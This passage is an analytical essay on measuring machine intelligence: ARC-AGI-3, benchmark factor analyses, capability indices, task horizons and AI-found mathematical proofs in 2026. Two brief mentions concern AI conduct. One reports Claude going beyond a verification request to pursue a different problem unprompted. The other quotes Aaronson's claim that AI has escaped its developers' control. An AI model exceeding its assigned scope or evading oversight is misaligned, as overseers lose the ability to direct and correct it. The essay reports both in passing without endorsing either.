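A sound test with no leaked answers can still measure the wrong thing. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that benchmarks measure skill, while intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) summarises his objection by saying that developers can "buy" performance with large amounts of data. If one student learns to solve a type of equation after ten examples and another needs ten thousand, they may get the same exam mark, but Chollet would call the first more intelligent.

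His ARC tests try to limit how much prior training can raise a score by using unfamiliar puzzles that require very little knowledge. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The winning entry in the 2025 competition on the second version scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

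The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, a set of small turn-based games without instructions. Players have to explore each game, discover its goal, work out how it behaves and plan their moves. People can solve all of the games, though not every player finishes every level. The number of actions a player needs is a direct measure of learning. The foundation, which runs the tests, describes intelligence in its *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* as a "conversion ratio" between information from the environment and behaviour.

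When ARC-AGI-3 came out, leading models scored below 1%. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that Chollet said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 still scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

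Astra achieved this with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. With the foundation's standard software, which keeps only the notes a model writes down, its best score was 62.7%. The software mattered more than the reasoning effort, since Astra scored 96.7% even with its effort set to "none" when it could keep its hidden state. A benchmark score therefore measures a model together with its software, and a low score may mean only that the software was unsuitable.

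Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launching the test, ARC Prize had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even when they solved a game. The median comes from players who completed the level, out of about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize hadn't selected for skill at puzzles. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original standard was the second-best human result, but that this depended too much on lucky early choices. Astra's result therefore shows that it learned faster than a typical person, but not necessarily faster than the best person.

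Counting actions also leaves out preparation before the game. Astra had trained on far more text than anyone could read, and its developers could have had it practise on thousands of similar games. People also bring years of experience to a new game, but Chollet's definition would count both their experience and Astra's training. ARC Prize points out that the games are small, have fixed rules and lack the open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. The result is still good evidence against the view that language models can only repeat skills from their training data, because it is hard to explain by memorisation how Astra quickly solved games it had never played.

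### A general factor across models

Scores on different tests might also reflect something general if they rise and fall together. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single general intelligence, *g*, to explain this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar general factor by treating language models as the test-takers.

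He collected the published scores of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis uses the 19 models that had scores on all of MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the five scores that accounts for the most variation between models. That sum would account for about 20% of the variation if the scores were unrelated, and all of it if they were perfectly correlated.

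| Models compared | Number of models | Variation due to the shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| All models with five scores | 19 | 90% |
| The same models, after removing the trend over time | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 77% |

The correction for time matters because later models are better at nearly everything. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies also increase together, but only because both increase with age. Krakauer therefore estimated how fast each benchmark's scores were rising, and found that models that beat the trend on one test also beat it on the others. In people, a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation between scores.

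Krakauer attributes the fall from 92% to 77% to developers specialising their models in different ways. In a smaller analysis of four benchmarks, the share fell to 64% after September 2024, but only four models were available. He admits that the samples are small. Another possible explanation is that some tests had become too easy. When several models score close to the maximum, the differences between them are mostly noise, and noise on one test doesn't predict noise on another.

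Krakauer also subtracted the shared factor from the scores and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative. He takes this to mean that getting better at one kind of task tends to make a model worse at another. But the subtraction alone would produce most of this result. The five tests have almost equal weight in the factor, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remaining scores then add up to roughly zero. If five quantities vary by similar amounts and always add up to zero, their average correlation is −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. The trade-offs may be real, but this average isn't evidence of them.

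Other analyses find a strong shared factor too. Krakauer cites a study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 benchmarks, in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. In its 2025 article "Benchmark scores = general capability + Claudiness", the research group Epoch AI found one dominant factor and a smaller second one. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on the second factor because, for their overall level, they were unusually good at acting as agents and unusually weak at mathematics and vision.

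A shared factor would show that people can predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others, and that developers' current methods tend to improve many skills at once. That would make these methods look very different from a long series of separate chess programs.

A common factor in the models' test scores would not show that the models contain a single general ability. Rich countries tend to have better roads, hospitals and schools, so one factor would account for much of the variation between countries, but no country has a "general infrastructure" that causes all three to improve. Similarly, larger training runs on more text might improve many separate skills. Ilić and Gignac interpret their factor as general achievement and found little evidence of an ability to reason about new problems. *Defining Intelligence* also concludes that the evidence supports artificial achievement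 more than artificial intelligence.

A shared factor also wouldn't show how high the ability is. Researchers have found evidence of a general factor in mice, which are far less intelligent than people. Tasks that every model fails can't contribute to the factor, because correlations depend on differences between models. If the factor is weakening, that isn't an objection to superintelligence, because a machine could be much better at some tasks than at others and still beat people at all of them.

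### Strange intelligence

Language models have a mix of abilities that would be very surprising in a person. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call human intelligence "familiar" and expect artificial intelligence to remain "strange". A strange intelligence is superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, and it sometimes makes mistakes that hardly any person would make.

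They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the use of information to achieve goals in many environments, but say any weighting of those goals and environments is arbitrary. They therefore conclude that a bizarre mistake doesn't by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, and that an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't show that the system has it. An IQ test, for example, may predict a person's other abilities because human abilities tend to go together, but a machine with the same score may not have those abilities.

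Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of a misleading mistake comes from image recognition. Researchers can make a program mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly by changing the picture so slightly that people see no difference. Experiments in 2019 showed that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the pictures that people can't see. Critics have taken these mistakes as proof that the programs don't understand what they see, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them with optical illusions, which nobody treats as proof that people lack general intelligence.

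Comparing machine mistakes to human optical illusions is fair for a single mistake, but less so for a weakness that persists. People who know about an illusion can check it with a ruler and allow for it in future. KataGo, a Go program, kept losing to versions of the same trick even after several rounds of training against it. A weakness also matters more if it affects more goals. A machine can still do most jobs if it misreads a few doctored pictures, but it will have trouble with nearly any long project if it can't notice its own errors.

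Chilson and Schwitzgebel think machines are much more likely to become superhuman in many areas than to outperform us at virtually everything. They expect people to keep some advantages as long as our minds work differently from machines. This is plausible for machines at about our overall level, because two different designs will usually have different strengths. It is less convincing for machines far above our level, since a large enough general advantage could outweigh any design weakness. A strong chess player who has never studied a particular opening will still beat a beginner who has. Whether people would keep any advantages depends on the particular tasks, and different architectures alone don't settle it.

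### The claim that human-level AI already exists

Other researchers think machines have already passed enough tests. In a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four researchers start from the idea that a general intelligence can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but say we can recognise clear cases without one, for example that people are generally intelligent and pocket calculators aren't. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of the argument.

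Their central argument is that it is only fair to judge language models as we judge other people. We judge that people are intelligent from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and no single test is decisive. By that standard, language models have given us more evidence than we usually require of a person.

Chen and colleagues also reject Chollet's emphasis on efficient learning. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. This is right about chess skill but doesn't answer Chollet. If both players then had to learn an unfamiliar game, most people would expect the one who learned chess faster to do better. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which came after the commentary, are a better answer to him than this comparison.

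In the Daily Nous discussion, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to judging intelligence by outputs. In principle, an enormous table could list a good reply to every possible conversation. A machine that looked up its replies in the table would pass any written test without being at all intelligent. Maudlin concluded that how a system produces its answers is relevant evidence, and that we can reasonably judge a machine differently from a person who behaves the same way.

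The table shows that behaviour and intelligence are different, but behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 possible strings of 100 words, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No actual machine works by such a table, so one that replies well to unexpected questions must be doing something else. Maudlin answered that language models prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that the models are unintelligent. He is right that the origin of an answer matters. Contamination is an ordinary example, because a correct answer is much weaker evidence if the model has seen it before.

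Another commenter, Daniel Story, noticed that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by comparison with humans, but accuse critics of human-centred bias for pointing to tasks that require a body. The dispute is partly about which tasks count as cognitive, and more test results won't settle that.

If Chen and colleagues are right, human-level AI already exists, so Chalmers's first premise is no longer a prediction. People would also have made it by a method that they can extend with more data, more computing power and better algorithms. This would remove one of the main doubts about superintelligence, but the claim that AI can go far beyond human level would still need its own support.

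### Why human-made tests run out

Most tests are poor at measuring ability above the human level, because someone has to write the questions and know the answers. If a panel of experts writes a science exam, a machine that knows as much as the panel gets full marks, so a machine that knows far more can't score higher. It might even score lower, because its correct answers would be marked wrong wherever the answer key has errors.

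Tests that people mark by judgement have a similar limit. A marker can tell a good essay from a poor one, but may be unable to tell whether a proposal for a new theory is brilliant or subtly wrong. A marker who can't follow an answer has to judge it by how convincing it looks. Landgrebe and Smith cite evidence that language models used as markers give higher marks to longer answers and too much credit for citations and formatting, so replacing human markers with today's models doesn't remove the problem.

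Some kinds of test avoid the limit. Two chess programs can play each other, and a forecast can be compared with what happens. Checking a solution may also be much easier than finding it, as with a formal proof or a program that has to run faster. ARC-AGI-3 avoids the limit by counting actions. People designed every game and know how to win it, but a machine can still outperform them by winning in fewer actions. However, each of these methods measures only one kind of superiority.

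### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test becomes useless once most models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests so that newer and harder ones can take over from older ones. It uses a statistical model from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The method estimates all three together from a large table of scores. This lets researchers compare two AI models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. Only differences in C matter, as with Elo ratings, so Epoch AI chose the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150.

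Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, up from the previous record of 169. In September, Epoch had estimated that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that rate continued, the best system in November 2028 would score about 202, which is 28 points above Fable 5.2. That lead would be 1.4 times GPT-5's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

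Nobody can tell from the scale what such a system could do. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and α is 0.1. The formula predicts a score of about 92% for a system at 174, 99.4% for one at 202 and 99.97% for one at 230. So for any benchmark that today's best systems have nearly mastered, the formula predicts only that a system at 202 will make hardly any mistakes. The index can't be used to tell whether that system could run a company or discover new physics, because no benchmark on the scale measures these things.

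Epoch AI can extend the scale by adding harder benchmarks, but it can place them only after AI models have taken them. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, there is no way to tell from the scores whether it is slightly too hard or impossibly hard. The index also has no fixed point for the best human performance. Even if experts took all the tests, their position on the scale would depend on which tests Epoch AI had included, and a machine that ranked above them might still be worse at most of what they do.

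### The length of tasks

The evaluation organisation METR uses a measure called the time horizon, which is easier to interpret. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and used those times to estimate each AI model's horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

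A system that could do an eight-hour task would need about eight doublings to do one that takes a working year, or 2,000 hours. At seven months per doubling, this would take a little under five years. Reaching 80,000 hours, a forty-year career, would take about three more years.

These numbers are meaningful in human terms, but they measure only human work. A project can take a person a year because it has many parts, even if none of them is very hard, just as copying out an encyclopedia by hand would take months. A system with a one-year horizon might therefore be no better than a patient professional at any step, and it would fail at half of the year-long tasks. Tasks that no person can do can't be measured this way, because they have no human completion time. METR also has to find out how long tasks take people, and paying experts to spend a year on each of several dozen projects would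 be extremely expensive.

Long horizons matter more for another route to superintelligence, which is to run many fast copies of a system that can reliably do year-long projects in nearly all fields. The argument about fast emulations of human experts would apply to such a system. METR's trend is evidence that present methods are moving towards one in software. Showing the same for other work would require measurements in those fields, and success rates much higher than half.

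### What turns a trend into evidence

Without further assumptions, past test scores show only that machines can reach the scores they have already reached. A rising trend supports the claim that present methods can reach superintelligence if we assume that whatever produced the past gains will keep producing them up to that level, and that the test will still measure the same ability there.

The curve alone can't justify the first assumption. Krakauer fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-shaped curve to the best scores on five benchmarks over time. For GSM8K and MATH, the straight line fitted best, although it must eventually pass 100%, the maximum possible score. For HumanEval, the best fit was a curve that levels off at 104%. The method failed to find the known limit on these three tests, and using it to find an unknown limit on intelligence would be at least as hard.

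A forecast has better support when we know why scores rise. According to Genewein and colleagues, scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power behind it, have predicted performance very accurately over limited ranges. The laws also predict that gains eventually level off, and researchers have found cases where simple versions fail.

Progress usually slows as it approaches a limit, so a trend that shows no sign of slowing is still some evidence that machines are not about to reach one. Fable 5.2's score was above Epoch AI's earlier trend. This makes a limit just above today's best models less likely, but it is little evidence for or against one much further away.

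Expert forecasts add little to the evidence from test scores and trends. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when people expect AI to beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Forecasters were asked to assume that this would happen by 2100, so even someone who thought it almost certainly impossible could have given a date. The milestone is also lower than superintelligence, because an AI could beat nine out of ten professionals in an occupation without greatly exceeding the best one. A forecaster's probability that it will ever happen would be more relevant, but much of the evidence behind it would be the same scores and trends, so counting it as separate evidence would be a mistake.

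## Solving problems that people had not solved

Open problems avoid two weaknesses of ordinary benchmarks: leaked answers and answer keys limited to what people already know. If nobody has proved a conjecture, the training data can't contain a proof, and a system that finds one has succeeded where everyone who tried had failed.

However, the label "open" can be wrong for obscure problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a list of problems that Paul Erdős posed. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, but people had solved some of them years earlier. A model could appear to solve such a problem by reproducing a proof from an old journal article. That explanation doesn't work for the most famous problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians would already know about a published proof.

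### The results of 2026 and their denominators

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Ten more results followed in August. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, there had been no progress on the main question in each case for at least a decade. OpenAI began training another model on August 28. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by September 21 the model had resolved more than 100 open problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians.

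On October 6, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, collected the figures that put the release in proportion:

- OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with a solution or some progress are about 9% of the total.
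- OpenAI says 63% of the 372 are fully solved. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000. For another 27%, the model solved special cases.
- 42% of the results have a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.
- OpenAI withdrew three papers and repaired 14 others.
- Each result used about three hours of computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000.

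The 6% rate is hard to compare with a human success rate. People had solved none of these problems, but only because solved problems were taken off the list. A new team of equally good mathematicians might also have solved a few. The rate also depends heavily on who chooses the problems. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, while a commenter on Understanding AI guessed in August that the company's model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* proposes a fixed set of unsolved problems to provide a stable "denominator". AI systems had solved three of its 50 problems by August.

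A fairer comparison is with how fast people solved famous problems in the past. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a full year was four. Mathematicians solved some of the recent ones with heavy help from AI, so the count measures what people and machines achieve together. But the mathematicians were mostly the same as the year before, so AI must account for most of the increase.

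### Three famous problems

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that a formula for the number of primes below any number x is never off by much more than √x. One of the October papers limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). This is far weaker than what the hypothesis implies, since for x = 10^16, √x is a hundred million and x^(7/8) is a hundred trillion. But nobody had previously proved a limit of x raised to any fixed power below 1.

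On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with internal versions of the company's model, Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. As Yates points out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), a Lean check can't establish that people wrote down the right theorem. But experts can check the theorem's statement much more easily than its proof. The statement of the October result, for example, takes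 only nine lines.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time, with some quantity becoming infinite. OpenAI answered in September that it can, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, writes that the company spent at least about $15 million on computing. OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disagree about who contributed what, but they agree that the solution builds on an approach pioneered by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

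The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns problems where finding the best solution takes too long, so people settle for a good one. One example is splitting the members of a social network into two teams so that as many friendships as possible run between the teams. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the conjecture. Unless every NP-hard problem has a fast method, even a superintelligence will have no fast way to guarantee more than 87.8% on every network.

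### How a model refuted two hypotheses

The best-documented case comes from computer science. Suppose you have a list of n numbers and want to know whether any three of them add up to zero. In the list −9, −4, 2, 7, 15, the numbers −9, 2 and 7 do. Trying every set of three takes about n³ steps. A faster method goes through every pair and looks up whether the list contains the number that would bring the sum to zero, which takes about n² steps. Computer scientists call this problem 3SUM. After decades without a much faster method, they adopted the hypothesis that there isn't one, meaning that no method can reduce the exponent 2 by any fixed amount. A similar hypothesis was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places in a network takes about n³ steps. Researchers then showed that many other problems must be hard if these two are.

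*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both hypotheses with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Claude discovered the central algorithm. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that are secure only if a related problem is hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases, in one session of 16 million tokens (about 12 million words) without any human input.

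The new method has no practical use yet. For a billion numbers, the lower exponent reduces the number of steps by less than 2%, and the method's fixed overheads are enormous. Even without the overheads, it would not halve the work until lists reached about 10^376 numbers. The result is important because it shows that the number of steps can grow more slowly than n².

Researchers already knew how to turn both problems into a question like this. There are two large groups of N people, and everyone speaks some of the same D languages, where D is much smaller than N. Given a list of pairs with one person from each group, how many languages does each pair have in common?

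One way to answer is to go through the list and compare the languages of each pair. Another is to use fast matrix multiplication, which produces the whole table of N² pairs at once, including pairs that are not on the list. If there are 100 languages and the list contains a tenth of all pairs, the first method takes about 10N² steps and the second takes slightly more than N². Refuting the hypotheses required a method that takes substantially fewer than N² steps.

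Claude's algorithm modifies a matrix multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. That method repeatedly splits a large multiplication into smaller ones, forming a tree with simple multiplications at the tips. Claude's version follows only the branches that lead to pairs on the list. Each pair needs many tips, but it shares all except one of them with many other pairs, because Coppersmith's method relies on an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Without this sharing, a long list might need nearly all the tips. In the example, the algorithm reduces the work to about three quarters of N², ignoring fixed overheads. The guarantee applies only if each group has at least 10^36 people, but that is enough for a proof about what happens as lists grow without limit.

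Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same strategy with other identities, but it hadn't worked. After Anthropic sent them Claude's algorithm in September, they simplified it and found a way to explain it to non-experts. They replaced Claude's link between the language question and the original problems with previously published links. They also strengthened the algorithm so it can answer questions about single pairs without seeing the list in advance, and used this version to refute parts of three more conjectures. An Anthropic model later proved the main results in Lean.

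Other people soon improved on this. Karingula and Lovett used groups of AI agents to shorten the explanation of the central algorithm from about 18 pages to seven. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) presented a different method for 3SUM that takes about five pages to explain in full. It works only for whole numbers and, unlike the October method for whole numbers, relies on random choices. But a version of it also beats the supposed limit for finding five, seven or any larger odd count of numbers that add up to zero, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to do. The method's main trick had appeared in a 2010 paper about a different subject.

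### A better kind of thought, or more of the same kind

In the 3SUM case, Claude seems to have done more of what people already do. It combined ideas from 1981 and 1982 with a strategy that two leading experts had already tried. Like the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves, human researchers had missed something well within their ability to understand. Once they saw the solution, they used it to find new results within weeks.

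In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes one of his favourite tricks, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. OpenAI's model used it to solve two problems that he considers as far apart as they could be. People can use the trick too, but few know both it and the two problems. A system that remembers nearly all published mathematics can try many more combinations of methods and problems than any person.

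The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture looks less familiar. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. In messages to her husband, quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she said that this one relies on a completely new and bizarre code, "some alien craziness". She found the paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it, and she suspects there may be another proof that uses a more natural code. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it passed 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

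A proof's length isn't evidence of a superior kind of thought, though. A machine that can write millions of lines has little need for a short argument, and the 3SUM result shows how much people can sometimes shorten a first proof. Unfamiliar ideas are better evidence, but people's new ideas often look bizarre at first too.

The proofs that people have understood so far are also a biased sample, because experts will understand the most human-like ones first. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) notes that experts have understood the proof of the weaker October result about primes, but not other recent AI proofs. If specialists still couldn't see why the remaining proofs work after years of study with AI help, that would be evidence against Deutsch's view that people can understand anything a machine can, but a few weeks of confusion isn't.

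The results show that these models don't just repeat expert opinion. Researchers treated the 3SUM hypothesis as probably true and built on it for decades. Fischer (2026) writes in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that many results that relied on it are now "vacuous". In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation if it had the right extra information. Most experts expected that it couldn't, but OpenAI's model proved that it could.

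Which kind of thought this is matters little under performance-based definitions of superintelligence, because a machine that finds in hours what experts missed for forty years outperforms them.

### Problems that remain, and who chooses them

P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, is still open. Herbst (2026) reports in *167 Years, Then a Week* that in November Anthropic released a proof resolving a problem computer scientists had treated as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. Machines' failure to solve P versus NP doesn't show that they are close to a limit, since people have failed too.

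The ranks of elliptic curves may be more informative. An elliptic curve is given by an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how many independent solutions it has in fractions. Nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A computer can check that a curve has a high rank, and Epoch AI has written an automatic checker for such curves, but easy checking doesn't guarantee fast progress.

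People also chose most of the problems that AI has solved. Claude's work on 3SUM is a partial exception, because it went beyond what the employee had asked for, but the employee had still chosen the area. Mathematicians had spent many years identifying the questions that seemed deep, stating them precisely and connecting them to other questions, so a large part of the work was done before AI systems received them. To show that they can match people at choosing problems, machines would have to pose questions that mathematicians later judge important. That judgement may take decades and depends partly on human taste.

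### Fields where checking is slow

Mathematics suits present AI systems because they can fail many times with little loss. Suppose a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. In 500 attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. If a computer can recognise a correct proof, the failed attempts waste only computing time. But if each check were an experiment that took a week, and a laboratory could run only one at a time, checking 500 attempts would take nearly ten years. Automatic checking also helps in training, because a developer can reward a model for correct proofs without asking a person to judge each one.

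Protein design is a useful comparison because laboratory tests can show clearly whether a design works, though they are slow and somewhat expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes proteins that general-purpose models designed by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets. OpenAI put the overall binding rate at 11%, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026). Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the general-purpose models didn't do this work alone.

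An 11% success rate can be very useful to a laboratory that tests a hundred designs and needs only one to work, but it doesn't show that the models are better than the best existing methods. In 2023, the developers of a specialised program called RFdiffusion reported that 19% of its designs bound to their targets. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because some targets are much harder than others. Binding is also only the first step towards a drug, which has to be safe and effective in people, and testing that takes much longer than testing binding.

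Robots are further from human level. Artificial Analysis's *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) reports a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid through ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. OpenAI built Astra as a general-purpose language model, so this is good evidence of breadth, but not of superhuman performance. A person controlling the same robot through text commands might also do badly, but most people succeed at everyday tasks with their own bodies far more than 61% of the time.

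These fields also differ in how much failure matters. OpenAI's model could fail on 94% of its problems and still change mathematics, because people keep the correct proofs and discard the rest. Chess programs, however, had to be reliable to beat champions. Many jobs also require reliability. A robot that drops one patient in ten is useless in a hospital, even if it is better than any nurse on its best days.

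### How mathematicians interpret the results

Scott Aaronson draws the most sweeping conclusion, that the Singularity has already started but is "wildly unevenly distributed", since he still has to unload his own dishwasher. He recalls that twenty years ago, even sceptical computer scientists would have said to panic when AI solved major mathematical problems and escaped its developers' control. Both have now happened, so he argues that honest sceptics must change their minds.

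He is right that people shouldn't raise the standard after every success, but what people expected in 2006 is not a reliable guide to what the results of 2026 imply. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent. Deep Blue showed that Hofstadter was wrong about what chess requires, and sceptics may similarly have been wrong about what mathematics requires. The comparison is imperfect because Deep Blue only played chess, while the models that solved open problems can do much more than mathematics.

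In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman defends moving the goalposts. He argues that deciding what counts as good research is part of a mathematician's job, and that a proof can lose value when machines make proofs easy to produce, just as gold would if someone invented alchemy. This is a reasonable view about what mathematicians should value, but it doesn't conflict with Aaronson's claim about what machines can do, because a machine has still proved the theorem even if the proof is worth less.

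Terence Tao suggested a more useful distinction in a December 2025 post on the social network Mathstodon. He doubted that current tools were close to genuine general intelligence, but thought they were acquiring "artificial general cleverness", an ability to solve many kinds of hard problems by ad hoc means, which could include brute force and tricks from the training data. Tao wrote this before the results described here, but his description still fits some of them well. For example, Claude's pruning of Coppersmith's algorithm was a clever use of an old trick.

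However, the distinction matters less as cleverness becomes more general. If ad hoc methods solved virtually every hard problem better than people do, the system using them would be a superintelligence under any performance-based definition. Tao's point is a better reason to doubt that ad hoc methods will get that far. A collection of tricks may work well on problems that resemble those in the literature but fail on problems that need a new framework. Mathematicians could test this by checking whether AI solves problems for which the literature has no suitable tools. The new code in the Unique Games proof may be an early example, but someone will have to understand it before mathematicians can tell.

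Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, expected AI's mathematical abilities to be uneven. In Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from before the summer's results, he said that a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, was a good baseline for what to expect from the best models. They have since gone far beyond it. His prediction about unevenness has held up better, because models are still much better at finding proofs than at explaining them, as Moshkovitz and Alpöge discovered.

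### From one field to many

Leech and colleagues question how original some of the results are. They quote an assessment of the weaker result about primes as "nothing much", and say that paper's contribution was making two existing methods work together. Even so, no person has solved 200 major problems across most areas of mathematics, let alone with a few hours of work on each. On the evidence of 2026, AI systems greatly exceed the best human performance at finding proofs, as djbinder also concludes. It is too early to say the same about mathematics as a whole, which also includes developing theories, choosing questions and explaining why a result is true.

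This superiority is already more general than a chess program's. AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game, while OpenAI used one model for number theory, geometry and quantum computing. Solving one of these problems can also require many different skills, such as finding relevant papers, trying small cases and abandoning a bad approach. People use the same skills in other research, so it would be surprising if none of this ability carried over.

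The results are therefore strong evidence that present methods can go well beyond human performance in at least one demanding intellectual field. They show that a model trained on human text can do better than the people who wrote it. They also make similar success likely wherever answers are as easy to check and there is as much room to improve on human work, as in much of programming and algorithm design.

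The evidence is much weaker for medicine, management or politics, where it can take years to find out whether a decision was right and nobody can discard failed attempts. People become good at this work with slow and unreliable feedback, so it must be possible to learn it that way. But the proofs of 2026 don't show whether present AI systems can learn it as well as people do, let alone whether they can greatly outperform the best people.
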